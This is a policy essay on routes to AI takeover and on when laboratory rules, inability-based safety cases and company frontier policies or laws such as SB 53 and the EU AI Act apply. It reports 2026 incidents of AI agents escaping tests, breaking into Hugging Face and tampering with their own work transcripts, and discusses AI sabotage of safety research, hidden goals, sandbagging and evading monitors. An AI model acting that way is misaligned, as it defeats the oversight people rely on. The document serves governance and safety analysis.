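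The reason takeover from minimal resources is impossible matters more, because it may also affect the other routes. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that AI becomes far more capable than people. If it does, she gives the three routes probabilities of 4, 10 and 10 percent, and if it doesn't, she gives them all zero. Her average for each route is the same as before, and her total is 11.1 percent. If she then learns that better computer security will stop every escaped AI, her total falls only to 9.5 percent. But if she learns that escaped AIs will fail because AI will never become far more capable than people, her total falls to zero.

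Ruling out one route to takeover could even make another more dangerous. If people were sure that no AI could take over from a rented server, they might feel safer about giving AIs control of power grids and weapons. Suppose this raised Ana's original estimate for takeover by an AI that had been given power from 5 percent to 8 percent. Her total would then be 12.6 percent, higher than when she thought a lone AI could take over the world.

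## Why the starting point decides when laboratory rules must apply

When safety rules must apply depends on whether an AI could take over from minimal resources, though the case for existential risk does not. If an AI can become dangerous only after people have given it power, they can check it at each step before giving it more. If an AI needs almost no resources to take over, it could be dangerous as soon as training has made it capable enough, when perhaps only its developer knows it exists.

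### From training to physical control

A model can pass through six stages:

1. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights. The model may already be running commands on computers, because developers train agents by having them attempt tasks.
2. In internal testing, staff and sometimes outside experts measure what the model can do.
3. In internal deployment, employees use the model for the company's own work, such as writing code and running experiments.
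4. In a limited release, selected customers or government agencies get access.
5. In a wide release, anyone can use the model, or download its weights if the developer publishes them.
6. In the last stage, customers connect the model to physical systems such as factories, power grids or weapons.

These stages overlap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that Anthropic's staff were already using the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Lawmakers who want tests before internal deployment would therefore have to define when that deployment starts.

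Internal deployment can also give a model more power than a release does. A customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that an internal research model may be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AIs. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Anthropic reports that AIs completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

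The three routes to catastrophe become possible at different stages:

| Stage | Takeover from minimal resources | Takeover from a granted position | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Possible if a capable model can reach outside computers | Not yet | Not yet |
| Internal testing | Possible, and easier if safeguards are off | Not yet | Not yet |
| Internal deployment | Possible, with more ways out | Possible if the model runs much of the company's research | Only inside the company |
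| Limited release | Possible | Unlikely while few organizations use it | Barely begins |
| Wide release | Possible, and anyone can run a copy if the weights are public | Grows as AIs get important jobs | Begins as organizations replace people |
| Control of physical systems | Possible, but the AI never needed this stage | Most dangerous | Hardest to reverse |
| **Rules that come too late** | Those that start at release | Those that start once people can't do without the AIs | Those that wait for an AI to misbehave |

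In the first column, the danger starts with training, because training gives the AI the ability to take over and an AI acting alone needs little else. Release would add customers, money and connections, but it can get those for itself. A rule that applies only from release could therefore come too late to prevent a takeover.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar argument in January 2025. A powerful AI can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because employees could misuse it, thieves could steal its weights, or it could try to escape. Regulators test cars and toys before they go on sale because the main danger is to the customer. METR thinks powerful AI is more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which people have to secure long before deploying them.

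Some of the 2026 incidents fit this argument because they happened during tests inside the companies. In September, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training again because its security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. None of these models came close to taking over the world, but a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-ins.

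If takeover from minimal resources is impossible, rules have more time to work. A developer could release a model to a hundred customers, watch what it does and withdraw it if necessary. A regulator could require a year of safe office work before a hospital let the model control its equipment. Each step would produce evidence before the model had enough power to do irreparable harm.

Internal deployment would still deserve some attention. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AIs are as good as expert AI researchers, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A company that let those AIs run its research would give them a strong position without releasing anything. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such AIs could falsify safety experiments or hide dangerous goals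 in the data that trains later models. Through such sabotage, a model that couldn't take over from a rented server might shape a successor that people put in charge of an army. The successor would get that command years later, but the best time to stop the sabotage would be while it was happening in the laboratory.

### Rules for the time before release

Testing is the most obvious thing to do earlier. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, forecast what their next model will be able to do, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. The drawback of earlier testing is that staff couldn't use their best model until the tests were finished. Developers already rush their tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before its release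 instead of weeks.

Earlier tests also have to be safe themselves. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because they can't tell whether a model could do a task if it refuses. But if takeover from minimal resources is possible, the test itself may be the most dangerous moment so far, and developers would need to contain the model before they knew how capable it was.

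Protecting the weights has to start even earlier. METR points out that even if a company stops offering a model or tells its staff not to use it, someone can still steal the weights from storage. Clymer and colleagues want security that can stop both AIs and very well-funded attackers from taking the weights. They say this would take years, and that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation. A developer that expected to train a dangerous model in 2029 would therefore have to start by 2027, with no such model to test and perhaps little public support for the expense.

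A third kind of rule limits what a model and its users can do inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving employees different levels of access according to what they need, having one team supervise internal use, and having a separate board oversee decisions about it. Clymer and colleagues would add tools that detect AIs using the company's computers for unauthorized work. Such tools are hard to get right. Charnock and colleagues note that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, which are among the main things a monitor would read.

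All of these measures are hard for outsiders to check. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and rivals find its faults, but nobody outside sees an internal model unless the company chooses to show it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their plans and results before and during the tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, how the company controls them and who has access. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted auditors, because the full reports could help competitors, or help a misaligned model evade its monitors.

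Reports can also come too late. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AIs fully automated AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A company that reported every three months would then make more than two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, between reports. The estimate relies on limited data, but even a much smaller speedup would favor continuous monitoring over periodic reports. METR took a step toward continuous monitoring by designing its 2026 review of four AI companies to be repeated regularly rather than at each release.

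In a November 2026 forum post, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which companies would use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then see what a company was working with. But the rule would not cover training or testing, and it would give companies a reason to release their best models sooner. That would be a mistake if a model could take over from a rented server.

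### Proving that a model could not do it

Before a model has done any real work, its developer has little evidence about how it will behave. It may still be able to show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is called an inability argument, and it can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the version set out in *Safety Cases* (2024), the developer has to establish six things:

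1. A team of testers has listed ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted them.
2. The team has designed easier tasks, such that a model that fails them could not carry out any plan on the list.
3. The model fails these tasks even after extra training on them.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever abilities the model has.
5. The model will not become able to do the tasks by learning or being modified while it is in use.
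6. The testers are about as good at thinking of dangerous plans as the model and its users are.

Suppose a model's plan is to escape, earn money and rent more computers. Testers give the model a server and a small budget and ask it to keep a copy of itself running for a month. If it can't do that even with training and help, it probably can't do it secretly while security staff are looking for it.

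This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. The chance of a takeover equals the chance that the model tries, multiplied by its chance of success if it does. If the chance of success is close to zero, so is the chance of a takeover, however likely the model is to try. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

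Testing works best against takeover from minimal resources because testers can cheaply reproduce the starting point by giving the model a server, a bank balance and an internet connection. They can't reproduce the last step, in which the AI gains some decisive weapon or leverage, but they don't have to if the model reliably fails an earlier step that the takeover requires.

To rule out takeover from a granted position, testers would need to know what people will give the AI later. A model that can't pay for its own server might do enormous damage from inside an air-defense system. Testing one copy also reveals little about what a million could do together. An inability argument that was sound when the company released the model could therefore fail three years later, even if nobody had changed the model. The developer would have to make the argument again for each important new job the model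 was given.

The argument is irrelevant to gradual loss of control, which can happen without any model attempting a takeover. A developer could rule this danger out only by showing that its product wasn't good enough to replace many people.

Even where inability arguments work best, test failures prove less than they seem to. A model that fails a task 100 times out of 100 could still have a true success rate as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Showing this way that the rate was below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 failures in a row. The argument therefore depends on the test tasks being much easier than the real plan. A model might also fail on purpose, so testers need evidence that it isn't hiding its abilities.

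Developers sometimes confuse a model being unable to do something with it refusing to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", alongside a claim that safety training makes the system refuse forbidden instructions. But a model may be able to do what it refuses to do, and someone who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing.

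*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that a lack of money, servers or helpers becomes a weaker reason to call a model harmless as AIs get better at acting on their own, because they might acquire those things without anyone intending it. A developer who relies on that lack is assuming that the AI can't start from almost nothing, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. Current models can already do some of the earlier steps in artificial settings, so developers will increasingly need other arguments, such as that their security would stop the model or that it would not try.

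### What a rule has to achieve to be worth its cost

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The rule pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe without it is greater than

cost / (share of the risk removed × loss) = $1 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 1/50,000.

To reject the rule because of its cost, someone would have to be more than 99.998 percent sure that the catastrophe wasn't coming. They would have to be even surer than that, because an existential catastrophe would be worse than losing a year's output.

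Because the loss is so large, this calculation can justify almost any rule if someone claims it has even a tiny chance of helping. Suppose a ceremony costs $1 million and has a one in ten million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Its expected benefit is $10 million, so by this calculation governments should pay for it.

The ceremony might also have one chance in ten million of causing the catastrophe. A safety rule can do harm too, perhaps by driving research to a less careful country. The calculation supports a rule only if there is reason to think it would prevent more danger than it causes, and nobody has such a reason for the ceremony. The argument for the rule also doesn't rest on a chance so small that nobody could ever have evidence about it, since a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is 500 times the break-even figure. Finally, the $1 million that the ceremony would cost could buy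 other things instead, including better locks.

These replies deal with the ceremony, but they leave a serious problem for real rules. Nobody has measured how much any of them would reduce the risk, and the result depends heavily on that number:

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Costs $1 billion and halves the risk | 1 in 50,000 |
| Costs $1 billion and halves only the tenth of the risk that arises after release | 1 in 5,000 |
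| Costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the risk | 1 in 100 |
| Costs $1 trillion, including the benefits of AI that it delays, and halves the risk | 1 in 50 |

The second row shows how bad timing weakens a rule. If nine-tenths of the danger comes before release, the same money buys a tenth of the protection. Someone who thinks takeover from minimal resources is very unlikely could still support a cheap rule on internal testing, but would need much better evidence to support a trillion-dollar one.

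### If a few chips are enough

Rules for large laboratories are enough only if no one else can build dangerous AIs. Byrnes thinks others will be able to, because he expects someone to find an algorithm so efficient that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. One of them might be a student with a gaming computer, who would have no security department or board and whom regulators might not know about.

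It matters whether the AI is cheap only to run or also to train. If it runs on one chip but takes a billion dollars to train, only a few companies can create it. Rules for those companies could work, as long as nobody steals or publishes the weights. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so a developer that plans to publish has to consider everything anyone might later do with the model. If the AI is also cheap to train, protecting one company's weights hardly helps, since others can make their own.

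Training costs can also fall until a rule no longer applies. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today, that the cost falls by two-thirds every year, and that the law covers training runs above $100 million. The law would stop applying to such models after about two years, and after a little over eight they would cost $100,000. Rules for large laboratories would have given people some time to improve their defenses.

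Clymer and colleagues use "little compute" to mean less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, which could mislead someone thinking about small developers. That amount could be far more than any company has used so far, and it would be very hard to hide, so an AI that needed that much would be easier to regulate than one that needed only a gaming chip.

Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that AI development has to stop. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who expects AIs to trade.) They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it for a worldwide halt. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without risking catastrophe, which might take decades.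 In their judgment, the risk of losing control is low under a halt and high under light regulation like today's. They accept that a halt would be difficult to arrange and would delay the benefits of AI.

Supporters of a halt mainly argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so they would presumably want a halt even if training one always took a giant cluster. A halt would be easiest to enforce in that case, because governments could monitor the chips. If a gaming computer were enough, governments would have to monitor millions of homes or restrict research on algorithms. Barnett and Scher say more research is needed on what could control AI development besides chips and security. The possibility that small developers could build a superintelligence therefore makes a halt seem more necessary but also much harder to enforce. Its supporters' best reply is that a halt should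 begin early, before anyone discovers such an efficient algorithm. Stopping the largest projects might delay that discovery, though it wouldn't do much about a researcher working alone.

### Resilience and limits on power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take almost the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think its danger depends much more on the power people give it than on its intelligence. They would therefore limit that power through audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They would also make society more resilient, so that it can absorb attacks and accidents whoever causes them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and a failure at one company could then affect everyone.

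This approach is sensible for AIs that depend on people for their power. A bank can require two employees to approve every large payment, and an army can keep its weapons off any network an AI can reach. But such limits are not enough if an AI can take power that people refuse to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in them therefore depends a good deal on takeover from minimal resources being impossible, or at least very difficult.

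Resilience also helps if such a takeover is possible. Better-defended servers, stricter identity checks and companies that refuse to make dangerous DNA for strangers would each block something an escaped AI might try. These defenses work equally well whether the model came from a large laboratory or a student, so they help with the small-developer problem in a way that laboratory rules can't.

Barnett and Scher doubt that defense can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than for defense. Chan and colleagues explain that speed makes this worse. Although AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI, so resilience is more promising against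 an AI that relies on hacking than against one that can cause a pandemic.

### What no laboratory can fix

Gradual loss of control could happen even if every AI company followed every rule. Suppose each company tests its models before staff use them, nobody steals any weights, regulators receive honest reports, and no AI ever disobeys anyone. A bank then replaces 9,000 of its 10,000 employees with one of these models because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Other banks follow, and so do law firms, newspapers and tax offices.

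The danger here comes from thousands of decisions by the model's customers, whereas inspectors look for a dangerous model. No test could identify the version at which those decisions became harmful, because the same model might strengthen democracy in one country and weaken it in another. A developer that refused to sell to banks would probably lose their business to a competitor.

Laboratories could still help a little by reporting how much of their own work AI now does, which would give others an early sign of what is coming. But legislatures and voters should decide who owns the AIs, how governments tax them, and which public jobs must stay with people. They may have to decide long before any AI does something alarming enough to make them act.

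## What current company policies and laws cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a written policy on catastrophic risks from their own models. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. These policies were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI.

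Several of these policies and laws would apply to an AI that tried to escape from its developer. Fewer apply before release, and very few would make a company stop training.

### What happened to the replication thresholds

A threshold for autonomous replication is the most direct safeguard against takeover from minimal resources. All three companies once had a threshold that covered replication, but none now treats replication alone as a trigger for safeguards.

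Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate automatically. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", and reaching it would trigger only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for the stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no separate replication threshold.

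OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split up "model autonomy", which OpenAI had tracked as one category. Self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and safeguards, while replication became a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. To be tracked, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought nobody had yet worked out the threat from replication well enough to track it.

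OpenAI also defines replication narrowly, as severe harm that an AI could do without any of the abilities in the categories it tracks. A model that breaks into a server to copy itself therefore falls under cybersecurity, which OpenAI does track.

Google's first framework, from 2024, had an Autonomy domain (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Its threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, which almost exactly matches the scenario of a lone AI on a rented server. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has no domain of that name.

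Anthropic's reason for the change is partly convincing. Small open models can already install copies of themselves on poorly defended machines, so a threshold at that level would cover many models that pose no threat. But this is a better argument for raising the threshold than for removing it. A higher threshold might apply to a model that could keep growing while people tried to shut it down.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws, has three tiers for loss of control. The top tier comes close to describing an AI that could take over from minimal resources, since it includes a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

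### AI research as the main threshold

All three companies now have thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
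| Google | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The companies set thresholds for AI research because a model that could do a laboratory's work could quickly bring on the other dangers. It could also build its own successor. These thresholds would not cover a model that was mediocre at research but good at hiding, earning money and breaking into computers.

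Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

In July 2026, Anthropic added that a steady rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This makes sense for detecting an explosion in capabilities, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors slowed its progress as much as AI sped it up.

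OpenAI's lower threshold looks out of date. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If a day of an agent's work is worth as much as a day of an engineer's, each researcher already has the equivalent of about three assistants. Crossing the lower threshold only requires OpenAI to tighten its security, while crossing the higher one requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

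### Sabotage and escape

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" deals most directly with takeover by an AI that people have already given access or power. It applies when people rely heavily on AIs that have access to sensitive assets, and those AIs could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It could later matter in governments.

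At this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its AIs will not commit such sabotage. While the danger is only just plausible, the argument can rest mainly on what the models can't do. Later, the argument would also have to draw on monitoring, limits on what the models can access, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people.

Google has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get around basic oversight and to work out what situation it is in. A model reaches this threshold when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the risk periodically, including from dangerous kinds of internal use, and adds safeguards if needed, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

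This is a "tracked" level, which Google introduced in April 2026 for harm that is significant but less than severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, calls it arguably the most important of the new levels to get right, but says nobody can tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google has also merged misalignment and AI research into one risk domain, presumably, according to the post, because the two involve similar threats and remedies. That is true of a model working in Google's laboratories, but less so of one that has escaped and is not being used for research.

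OpenAI treats escape mostly as a cybersecurity risk. A model that reaches the High threshold for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment before the company uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its test environment or evade its monitors could leave the company unable to track any other risk. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. One early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

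OpenAI's model Astra tested these rules in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

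So a threshold can slow a company down before release, but only if the company recognizes how capable its model is. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face, and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

### When a company would stop

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

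Anthropic ended this unconditional commitment in Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the most careless would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

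Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that have crossed its AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

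That leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it promises in its policy to "strongly consider" pausing, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

The argument against one company pausing alone is stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose that five developers each have a 2 percent chance of building an AI that takes over from minimal resources. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 7.8 percent, so most of the danger remains. To show that its own pause would increase the risk, Anthropic also has to assume that its absence would make the other four developers more dangerous.

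OpenAI's and Google's policies also allow weaker safeguards depending on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Google recommends very strong protection for the weights of a model that can automate AI research, but says that the whole industry has to adopt it. Google may accept weaker security if other companies' similar models are no better protected.

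The policies also start to apply at different times. Google does its full assessment before a model's first external release. For its stealth and research thresholds, it requires safeguards before release or "high-risk internal deployment". For further development, the only safeguard it requires is security for the weights, though this also protects against a model stealing its own weights.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that do fully autonomous research on a large scale. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may use the model for weeks before the analysis appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

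### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behavior, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". OpenAI's threshold is much higher, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries,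 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

SB 53 would cover an AI escaping to a rented server if serious harm was foreseeable. But the law mostly requires companies to write, publish and follow a plan. It doesn't set a level of risk at which they have to stop, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million.

Its rules for reporting incidents are also narrow. A company must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have caused either. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tampered with records of their own work, which might meet that description.

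OpenAI describes its legal duties on internal use slightly more narrowly than the statute does. Its compliance document covers released models and, "in some cases," internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The statute lists that risk as only one example of what a company has to manage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including on catastrophic risk and internal use. The main difference in the case of an escaped AI is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

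The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. It places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies that put models with "systemic risk" on the European market. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of these risks.

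The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals (introductory passages that guide interpretation) also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Under the code, developers of a model that does go on sale should assess its risks over its whole life, including the period before release. The law probably doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company. Coverage is less clear for an internal model that writes the software for a commercial model or runs its training, since that work is arguably essential to a product. Kwon and Casper likewise found that unclear scope could let internal systems escape regulation in both the United States and Europe.

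### Promises to governments

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

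The companies will have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Internal controls could address escape and sabotage before release, but that will depend on what the standards require and whether auditors can see unreleased models.

The November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

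### The argument over internal use

In autumn 2026, incidents at AI companies led to a public dispute over the companies' internal use of their models. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argued that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI made a similar point to reporters in September. According to Gioino, Chan said internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and published tests may not reflect how companies have used those models. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Unreliable tools are a problem for any rule that relies on monitoring, because people can't read all the records themselves.

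Anthropic acknowledged that its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Such a rule would apply earlier than most requirements now in force. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make this documentation as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear power.

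EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools. The company said the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release.

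One objection to going further is that monitoring takes extra computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token a model produces, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. On the same chips, a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks. That is a real disadvantage against a rival that does no monitoring, but a small one if a single escape could lead to a takeover. The disadvantage would also shrink if a law required every developer to monitor.

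Thirty minutes may be too slow, though. In the Palisade experiments, a model could install its first copy in about that time, and someone would still have to respond to the alarm.

Anthropic may remove trade secrets and details that could help someone do harm from its public risk reports. It shares the complete versions with at least 200 employees. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, though its oversight trust can ask for a review at other times. Google commits to even less, since it brings in outsiders only when it thinks it needs them.

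Confidential inspection would protect a company's secrets without requiring the public to take its word. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safeguards in a secure space on its premises. The arrangement includes rules for publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. But OpenAI runs the program and is free to stop inviting inspectors, whereas a government inspector would not need an invitation.

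### Which routes to catastrophe the rules reach

| Policy or law | Earliest point at which it applies | Takeover from minimal resources | Takeover from a granted position | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risky internal use | Partly, through sabotage and AI research | Yes, first in AI companies and later in governments | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Development, for Critical models | Mostly through hacking ability | Partly, through safeguards for internal use | No |
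| Google's framework | Development, for the security of weights | Partly, through stealth and security | Partly, through high-risk internal use | No threshold |
| SB 53 | Internal use | Yes, as evading control | If the harm comes from a single incident | No |
| RAISE Act | Internal use, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Development of models bound for the market | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, as loss of control | Only in general terms |
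| White House accord | Internal controls | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | No known commitment |
| Paris Call | No fixed point | Only through testing and alerts | Only through testing and alerts | No known commitment |

Company policies and laws describe the danger of takeover from minimal resources reasonably well. Their weakness is timing, because few of them require proof of safety before a capable model starts running. OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest to requiring this, but a company can discover that a model has crossed the threshold only after training has made it that capable.

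Current policies and laws cover the risk of an AI taking over by using authority people have given it, but the coverage is good only inside AI companies and much more limited elsewhere. Once a bank or an army uses a model, its developer may know little about how much authority the model has. Anthropic's threshold mentions governments, but a developer can't inspect a ministry to find out whether its officials still make the decisions.

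Current policies and laws barely cover gradual loss of control. SB 53 only covers damage caused by a single incident, which gradual loss of control would not involve. The EU code comes closer, listing concentration of power among the broader risks developers should consider, but it sets no threshold for it. Google mentions "structural risks" without saying when they would become unacceptable. Anthropic's research threshold refers to rapid disruptions of the global balance of power, but a gradual loss of control could take decades and leave the balance between countries unchanged.

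OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Gradual loss of control also needs solutions at that level.
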